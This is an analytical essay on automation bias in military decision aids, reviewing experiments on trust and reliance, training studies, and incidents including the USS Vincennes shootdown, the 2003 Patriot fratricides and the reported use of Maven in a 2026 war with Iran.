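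*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) seems at first to report the opposite. It examines what people do when a machine and a person disagree. Such a disagreement preceded the mid-air collision of a passenger jet and a cargo plane in 2002. One crew descended, as its automatic system had instructed. The other crew's system told them to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

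Their participants, 126 undergraduates, had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of past bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity suggested that the safest route was the one with the fewest bomb sites and the least insurgent territory beside it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route. Each student made one choice, then rated the workload, the risk and their trust in each source.

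Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Other things being equal, a workload one standard deviation higher was associated with trust 0.25 standard deviations lower. Workload did not significantly predict trust in the officer. Students who saw more risk trusted the officer more, but perceived risk made no difference to their trust in the map.

The two studies are compatible because Daly's result is about use and Pearson and colleagues analysed trust. Daly's aid also saved people effort, since they could accept a recommendation with one click, whereas the map gave the students something else to interpret. Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether a tool is trustworthy is itself work, which a busy person may decide isn't worth doing. Under a heavy workload, people may therefore use an aid more if it is easy to accept, even as they trust it less, but may both use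 and trust it less if it takes effort to read.

The convoy study can't establish that workload lowers trust, because every student did the same task and only the workload they perceived differed. Students who distrusted the map may have found the choice harder as a result. The workload questionnaire also had low internal consistency (0.49), perhaps because it asked about physical effort in a task that needed only a mouse and keyboard. Daly varied the workload himself, so his study is better evidence of how workload affects reliance.

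Time pressure may also change what an operator looks for. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend to disregard contradictory information or not search for it, and that this can get worse when time is short. She therefore advised against high levels of automation in command and control, where conditions change and no aid is perfectly reliable. Her paper is mainly a review, so it gives reason to expect the problem on a warship but does not measure how large it would be there.

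### Distrusting a plan and staying close to it

Anchoring is the tendency for a final answer to stay too close to the first one a person saw. Suppose an officer would, without advice, warn an approaching aircraft when it is 40 nautical miles away, but her decision aid recommends 20. She considers this far too late and rejects it, but settles on 34. A log would record her rejection of the advice and a questionnaire her distrust of it, yet the advice has still moved her 30% of the way toward its figure. If the aircraft is flying at 480 knots, she sends the warning 45 seconds later than she would have without the aid.

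Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) suspected something similar in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, which reports an experiment meant to resemble military route planning. They recruited 247 people online to check plans for a fleet of delivery trucks. On each of four maps, participants tried to choose the regions that would bring in the most revenue. Each map came with a plan from a different simulated aid, and the plans were worth 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible total. The screen showed each delivery's value, so a careful novice could find and correct the faults.

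People trusted the perfect aid significantly more than the 40% aid, and their ranking of all four aids broadly followed accuracy. Even so, they performed significantly worse with each of the other three than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues conclude that people can detect a bad plan, say they distrust it, and still do worse because of it, possibly through anchoring.

The experiment doesn't quite show that bad plans did harm, because nobody planned a route without an aid for comparison. A person given a perfect plan can get a perfect score by leaving it alone. With a worse plan she has to solve part of the problem herself, so her score will fall unless she is a perfect planner, whether or not the plan itself does harm.

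Other results suggest that any anchoring was weak. If everyone had copied the plans, plan quality would have explained all the variation in performance. But it explained only 3.4% on the first map, 3.9% on the second and no significant amount on the last two. People may have learned to rely less on the plans, since their trust also fell over the session regardless of how good the aids were. A better test would give several groups equally poor plans with different mistakes and check whether each group's final answers contained the mistakes it had seen.

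People who said they knew a lot about algorithms tended to trust the aids more (a correlation of 0.25) and do worse at the task (−0.34). The pattern was the same for people who said they were familiar with route planning. These were self-reports, and some people may have exaggerated or paid little attention. Still, the result suggests that experience alone may not protect operators, since an officer who feels that she understands such systems may be less inclined to check them.

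### Soldiers and students given the same advice

Most of these participants were civilians, and military personnel may behave differently. *Leading the Convoy* compared the 126 students in the convoy task with 29 special operations members, whose average age was 38. A significantly higher proportion of the special operations group chose the route that neither the map nor the intelligence officer had recommended. They also reported a lower workload than the students (32 versus 46).

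The soldiers may have seen something in the map that the students missed, or they may have been too ready to reject advice. The comparison doesn't establish which route was safest, so it can't show which explanation is right. Its report that the soldiers perceived less risk is doubtful. It gives an average of 4.52 and a standard deviation of 1.79 for the students' perceived risk. Pearson and colleagues give the same two figures for the students' general tendency to trust, and the figures can't both occur on the five-point risk question they describe.

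A much larger experiment used a task closer to air defence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

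People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often when the adviser was extensively tested, and less often if they had done well in the practice rounds. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. People also switched more in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points for AI advice. That is sensible, because the harder pictures completely hid one of the identifying features.

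Horowitz and Kahn focused on what people knew about AI, combining tests of knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1. They estimate that people with the lowest scores switched answers after AI advice 20% of the time, and that this rate peaked at 25% for people with higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, beginners avoid AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts get the balance about right.

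A switching rate can't show whose reliance was appropriate, because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. The drop in switching at high index scores is also based on few people. Horowitz and Kahn's reported coefficients put the fitted curve's peak at an index of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

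The study's appendix shows that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. At 50%, switching does as much harm as good. This suggests that people who know more about AI may be better at choosing when to take its advice, although they may also differ in other ways, such as education.

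### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They contacted 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

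The study measured mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves. The last row of the table adjusts for participants' age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes toward it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer the AI had recommended | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
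| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and last rows differ because they are shares of different totals. The 3.9% for cadets is 20 of all 516 rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong in about 258 rounds. Twenty out of 258 is 7.8%, which is close to the adjusted 8.3%. The same calculation for the public gives 18.0%. The adjusted figures are the better measure of how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. Their margins of error are about 4 percentage points for the cadets and 3 for the public, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance.

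Kahn and colleagues call the result in the third row "algorithm aversion" and conclude that cadets and civilians were equally reluctant to take good advice. But if the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, cadets kept their answer in 229 of about 258 rounds with good advice, or 89%. Many of them must have had the right answer already and kept it because the AI agreed. The number of rounds supports this reading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 easier rounds with advice. The 516 must therefore include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start.

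A rough calculation suggests that the cadets may have been much better than the public at accepting good advice, as well as at rejecting bad advice. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the timed rounds were right as often, the cadets were wrong when the AI was right in about 59 rounds, and they switched to its answer in about 29 of them, or half. The public were wrong when the AI was right in about 382 rounds and switched in about 78, or a fifth. These numbers are only illustrative, because the timed rounds may have been harder or easier than practice.

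The count of wrong advice followed has the same problem, because someone who was already wrong and received wrong advice counts as having rejected it. The cadets' first answers were more often right, which gave them more chances to be misled, so correcting the count would probably widen the gap in their favour. The finding that cadets followed less wrong advice therefore seems secure.

Like Daly's participants, the cadets responded to how the aid was described. They switched almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. The article's descriptive tables give higher overall switching rates, so the ratio is safer to rely on than the exact percentages. The tested adviser was no more likely to be right in this experiment, although it is sensible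 to respond to evidence of testing.

Participants had to answer before they saw any advice, which also limited how much the advice could anchor them. On a ship, the label may appear at the same time as the contact, before the officer has formed her own view, so wrong advice could mislead officers more often there than it did in the survey.

### Was it their training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their military education, which includes teaching about AI. They acknowledge that they can't prove this, but they conclude that the results suggest training can reduce some of the biases. Several other explanations are possible.

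The simplest explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. A person who can tell from the tail shape that an aircraft is friendly can reject a recommendation of "enemy" without knowing anything about AI. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two options, even though there was no time limit and nothing was hidden. Many may not have understood the task or been trying. The cadets received the survey through their course director and may have taken it more seriously.

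The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure skill well. Guessing alone would give scores a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and the public's scores had one of 25. So most of the variation in their scores was probably luck, and adjusting for practice scores would remove little of the real difference in skill between the groups.

The surveys were also three years apart. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is fair for identifying aircraft but not for deciding whether to believe an AI's advice. The second is doubtful for this comparison group, because young people who have been to university are among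 the most likely to have used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. A public sample from 2025 might have behaved more like the cadets.

The data can test the role of AI knowledge more directly than any other part of the training explanation, and the results don't support it. The cadets scored higher than the public on the index of AI background, at 0.41 against 0.25. But once the analysis controlled for group, AI background did not predict whether people followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues say that the cadets start further along the earlier study's curve toward good calibration. Yet the fitted curve peaks almost exactly at 0.41, and the cadets' score would still be about 0.39 with the original weights. If that curve applied to the cadets, they should have switched more often than the public, but they switched less often.

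The cadets' attitudes are more suggestive of an effect of training. They were more excited about AI than the public and more likely to see benefits in it, but less likely to think it more accurate than people. Among the public, those who thought AI more accurate outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. These differences might come from a West Point education or from three more years of using chatbots.

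The main limitation is that people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The academy selects its students, fewer than half of those contacted took part, and 72% of the participants were men, compared with 43% of the public sample, which came from nine countries. Testing cadets on arrival and again after their AI courses would be more informative. It would be better still to randomly choose which sections of a course learn about automation bias first, and to test everyone before the other sections have the lesson.

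### What senior officers say they would trust

Training also has to suit what officers already think of AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of a hypothetical system and estimates how much each affects people's ratings. Officers read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in each. The ratings convert to a scale from 0 to 1.

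| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Fully autonomous instead of partly under human control | −0.09 |
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |

Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. Their trust did not change significantly depending on which other countries used the technology, even if those countries were adversaries.

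These answers show that senior officers don't trust AI unconditionally and that they care about much more than accuracy. But the descriptions told officers how many civilians the technology would kill, which an officer on watch can't know before deciding. The officers also received no advice to act on, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance. Lushenko also notes that a survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a real crisis.

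Trust and use can also diverge when a system is approved, before any operator uses it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, said that officers may approve systems they don't trust, and called this a serious problem. An operator whose commander has approved an aid may have to use it whether or not she trusts it, in which case how often she follows it would reflect her orders more than her trust.

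### What training can improve

According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train people who use these systems to understand their capabilities and limits, partly to reduce automation bias. Experiments have tried three kinds of training: telling people about an aid's limits, exposing them to its failures, and warning them about the mistakes people make with automation.

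The easiest training is to tell people about an aid's limits. This helped in the combat identification experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, where participants learned how reliable the aid was. But instructors need to cover when and how often an aid errs as well as why, since Dzindolet and colleagues found that reasons alone can raise trust in a poor aid. A clear explanation of how the aid works isn't enough alone. In the truck experiment, Frame and colleagues found that people understood a simple written explanation of the algorithm better than a flowchart or annotated tables, and preferred it, but this doesn't show that it helped them correct bad plans.

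Seeing a decision aid fail gives people a reason to check its advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) with 24 people, who ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later looked at more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, but this exposure did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. The experiment was small. Because an operator can look at the right data and still misread it, an instructor who wants fewer wrong decisions should also teach people how to interpret what they find.

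In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues used a simulated flight task to test the more direct approach of training people about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which they miss an event because the automation didn't alert them to it. Working in pairs made no difference to either. In air defence, such training might make an officer less likely to accept a wrong "hostile" label but no more likely to notice an attacker that the aid had labelled civil. The West Point experiment could not examine omissions, because people had no chance to reconsider an answer unless they received advice.

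None of these training experiments involved naval officers, and none shows how long the benefit lasts. Instructors also need to decide how many of the aid's errors to include. If an aid is wrong in 6 of 100 cases at sea but 30 of 100 in training, officers may learn to reject good advice. With only 6 errors per 100 training cases, each officer may see too few to learn what the errors have in common. One solution is to concentrate the errors in a few exercises and tell officers afterwards how rare such errors are in service.

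Practice should also include busy periods. An officer with 30 contacts and ten minutes can check only ten of them, however well she has learned to check, so she also needs to practise choosing which ten. For example, she might start with fast contacts near an airfield where the aid has often been wrong, and leave airliners in the middle of an airway until last.

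## Reliance on decision aids in combat

In an experiment, the researcher knows which advice was wrong and can count how often people followed it. After a mistaken shooting in combat, investigators have to work out what the aid displayed, what the operators believed and whether the display led to the belief. The USS Vincennes case is unusually well documented because the ship's computers recorded what its radar measured. Even so, a common account, that the computer identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification, is mostly wrong.

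### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, displays and missiles, detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing some 290 people.

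Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's recollections in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily inside its airway until the missiles hit. They also show its transponder sending a civil code throughout and its speed near the end at about 380 knots. Several crew members remembered it flying faster and diving.

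| Moment | Altitude on the tapes | One crew member's recollection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles from the ship | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft, its highest point |
| 15 miles from the ship | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| Missile launch | 12,950 ft | 6,000 to 7,000 ft |
| Missile impact | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

The crew's error began when they misidentified the aircraft. An operator first entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor then queried its transponder with a separate device and once received a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had to adjust the device's range by hand and had set it to cover Bandar Abbas. By the time the code arrived, the airliner had probably left that area, and the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large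 display. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him.

In the last minute or so, the sailor who coordinated tactical information repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's anti-air warfare adviser passed this on as fact. The adviser's console would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing, but he did not check it. He told the inquiry that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and found reliable. Meanwhile, other operators were reading the correct figures aloud. The ship's radio warning when the aircraft was 20 miles away gave its altitude as 10,000 feet, which matched the tapes.

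Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, favoured the medical team's suggestion of "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress misperceive data as matching what they expect. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a short account from the Navy's history office, blames a change of track number. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides was using. The number 4474 passed to a US Navy jet that was descending toward its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, the answer he received correctly described the jet instead of the airliner.

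The inquiry's timeline partly supports Cox's explanation. About two minutes before the launch, one operator briefly selected track 4474, which by then was a jet 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, much closer to the jet's speed than to the airliner's actual speed. Both explanations could be true, since a crew that expected an attack would be less likely to question a report of a dive. If Cox is right, the software contributed to the error by reassigning a track number while people were still using it.

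### Did the crew reject a correct identification?

Press accounts encouraged the idea that the machine was right and its operators were wrong. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that the inquiry blamed the operators, not Aegis. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that the ship's screens had clearly shown the correct speed and altitude. The inquiry supports both points, concluding that Aegis worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

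However, Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Its radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. The system measured the aircraft's position and movement, and the crew supplied the labels "assumed enemy" and "F-14".

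The measurements were also harder to use than "clearly shown" suggests. The captain mainly watched the large screens, which could not display altitude as it changed, so an officer had to read it from a small text display at his own console. Crowe recommended that the Navy look at adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens, and said that the captain needed a way to separate crucial data from the rest.

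The crew therefore relied too much on each other and on one reading from the identification device, and too little on the altitude readout. Their limited use of the readout was not under-reliance in the usual sense, because the readout gave no advice.

An aid that did give advice might have helped. The contact was inside an airway, sent a civil reply and flew at less than 550 knots, so the five-rule aid described earlier would have labelled it "civil". But the captain would have had reason to doubt that label. Fogarty records that Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civil codes and followed civil air routes. He also reports that US ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shooting, and that only two of those challenges were to airliners. A crew with that experience would expect a contact it challenged to be military.

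The reviewing officers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have changed the outcome. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought one item was unlikely to have decided the outcome, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. The captain had not acted on the "F-14" label alone. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft.

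The clearest sign of excessive trust in Aegis comes from David Carlson, captain of the Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had a less capable radar. Carlson judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it emitted no fighter radar signals and would not pass close to his ship. According to Cox, he took it for an airliner but did not share his view because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. His trust rested on the system's reputation, as it did for Muir and Moray's operators when they first used the pasteurisation plant.

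The first public account of the incident was also wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. Anyone relying on that account would have concluded that the crew had correctly read data that looked like an attack.

Fogarty concluded that the captain acted prudently on the information he had and that no US personnel were culpable. This finding about blame came from the service that fired the missiles, and it does not settle whether the crew used their equipment well. Cox adds that the Navy at first withheld part of the report from the public, including the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

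### The Patriot shoot-downs, 2003

Patriot software supplied the wrong label in two shootings during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas people had supplied it on the Vincennes. Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classifies each contact by comparing its flight with stored criteria, much as the five-rule aid does. The crew can require the system to wait for their approval, but Patriot has long had fully automatic modes, as Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) notes.

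On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to a summary of the British inquiry, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2004, the Tornado's descent met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Those criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, and their identification query got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

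The inquiry found several other contributing factors. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew knew little about the aircraft around them. Their training, which concentrated on generic threats, had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it.

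On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the software mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, reports that a commander ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, apparently as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, the crew relied on the system by leaving it in a mode that needed no further approval, not by accepting a recommendation to shoot this contact.

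The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own Patriot study in January 2005. It judged that the system had performed well against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. The board also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

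Those numbers make even a rare error dangerous. Suppose the software classified all nine missiles correctly but mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. It would also label about four friendly aircraft as missiles, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. Silence misled soldiers in the combat identification example for the same reason.

John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for much of his career, studied the crews after the shootings. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he attributes their unwarranted trust to their training as well as to the software. Testers had known for years that Patriot could misclassify contacts, but this had little effect on crew training. Crews mostly practiced routine drills, which did not give them the expertise to judge when the software was wrong. Hawley argues that supervising an automated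 system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, and that an operator without that expertise is not a real safeguard.

This diagnosis fits the British inquiry's findings about training. It is also more useful than saying that the crews trusted the machine too much, because a crew that can't recognise a false missile track can only trust the machine less by rejecting more labels, both correct and incorrect.

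### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military, helps people find and prioritise targets, both in real time and over hours or days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, it combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones and radar. Machine-learning models detect objects in the images. The display marks potential targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines. The system also recommends which aircraft or other platform should attack each target, and with which munition.

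The system also includes Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, which Georgia Tech says helps planners sort information and choose priorities.

The US military used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites several people familiar with US operations who said that tools such as Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders. US forces reportedly struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

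Adoption has also been fast. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding, and reports at the time said it had more than 20,000 active users. By September, a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 personnel (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The two counts may be based on different definitions of a user. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Pentagon is also extending it to supplies, readiness and budgets (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*), so many of the 100,000 may not be involved in targeting.

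### Speed and human approval

Officials present speed as Maven's main advantage and human approval as its main safeguard. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who heads the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also repeats a report that about 20 people in one Army corps used Maven to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. tportal's *Pentagon prelomio* relays a Reuters report in which Palantir likewise says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

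Critics doubt that approval is enough. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it. Lyngaas adds that US law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process the military can use AI. A commander could therefore meet the legal requirement by approving a recommendation that nobody had checked.

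The published figures are compatible with either careful or careless checking. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. If they reviewed 1,000 targets over a full day, working 12-hour shifts, they would have about 14 minutes per target. But 1,000 an hour is the system's capacity, and people may review fewer. The figures for the team of 20 and the strikes on Iran also come from separate reports. Planners may have examined many of the first day's targets months earlier, and far more than 20 people may have worked on them.

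These figures give the number of users, recommendations and strikes, but they do not measure reliance. That would require knowing how often operators rejected a recommendation and how often they accepted a wrong one. An approval rate alone would not be enough, as the comparison of operators A and B showed.

### The school at Minab

A disputed strike shows how hard it is to trace a mistake to a decision aid. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports at least 175 deaths, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed. The article also cites a *New York Times* report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible. The forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building.

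The US military has confirmed that it used AI tools to sift data in the war, but this does not establish that AI had any part in choosing the school. In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to ask Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, but their letter is not evidence that Maven did. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes a US senator as saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting at all, but that she needed to know for certain. Her first claim conflicts with the accounts of AI flagging targets elsewhere in Iran, so it is also weak evidence that AI played no part in choosing the school.

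The reported cause also fits several explanations. If a military database still listed the school as part of the base, an analyst could have selected it from there without any AI. Maven could also have recommended it from the same database, and an analyst could have approved it because it matched the records. In the second case, even an hour of checking would not have caught the error unless the analyst looked at something other than those records, such as a recent image of the playground. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know how the target was first selected and what the people who approved it looked at.

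In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

### Whether personnel will trust AI

Recent discussion in the US Air Force often treats too little trust as the problem. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports an expert's view that the service must build trust in AI, and a warning that enemies may use faster AI agents with less oversight. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

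Operators' comfort with a decision aid is a poor goal by itself. Patriot missile crews were trained to trust their system, and that training contributed to three deaths. New permissions could help by restricting what an agent may do in conditions where it tends to fail.

Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, has called for trustworthiness metrics focused on data and AI models, and for training across the workforce, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. Such metrics would describe the models, so the command would still have to measure separately how well people use them.

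### What a shooting can show about trust

Investigators rarely examine engagements that go well, so accident reports can't show how common over-reliance is. Suppose two air-defence forces each shoot down two friendly aircraft. In the first, the aid wrongly labelled 100 friendly aircraft hostile, and crews rejected 98 of the labels. In the second, it mislabelled only two, and crews accepted both labels. The accident reports could look identical, even though only the second force's crews accepted every wrong label. The first force needs a better aid, but the second needs to find out whether its crews ever check the labels.

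The effect of trust is also hard to isolate in a single accident. A working transponder, narrower criteria, a full set of radios or a few more seconds of waiting might each have saved the Tornado. The crew's trust in the label was probably necessary for the accident, but it cannot sensibly be assigned a percentage of the cause. Their decision to fire also does not show how much they trusted the system, because with a missile apparently about to hit them, they might have fired even if they had thought the label was probably wrong.

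The Vincennes tapes recorded the aircraft's altitude and many of the buttons that operators pressed. But investigators could not recover the most important actions, those at the consoles of the captain and his anti-air adviser, so they had to rely on testimony about what the two men had looked at. The altitudes in the table show how unreliable the crew's memories of those minutes were.

The Vincennes case alone shows that a navy can't assume an experienced officer will notice when what he hears conflicts with what his console displays. The adviser had served aboard for five years, and the captain had the highest confidence in him, yet he passed on a false report that he could have corrected by glancing at his own console. To learn how often officers miss such conflicts, a navy would have to record uneventful watches as carefully as Fogarty's team reconstructed the seven minutes of the incident.
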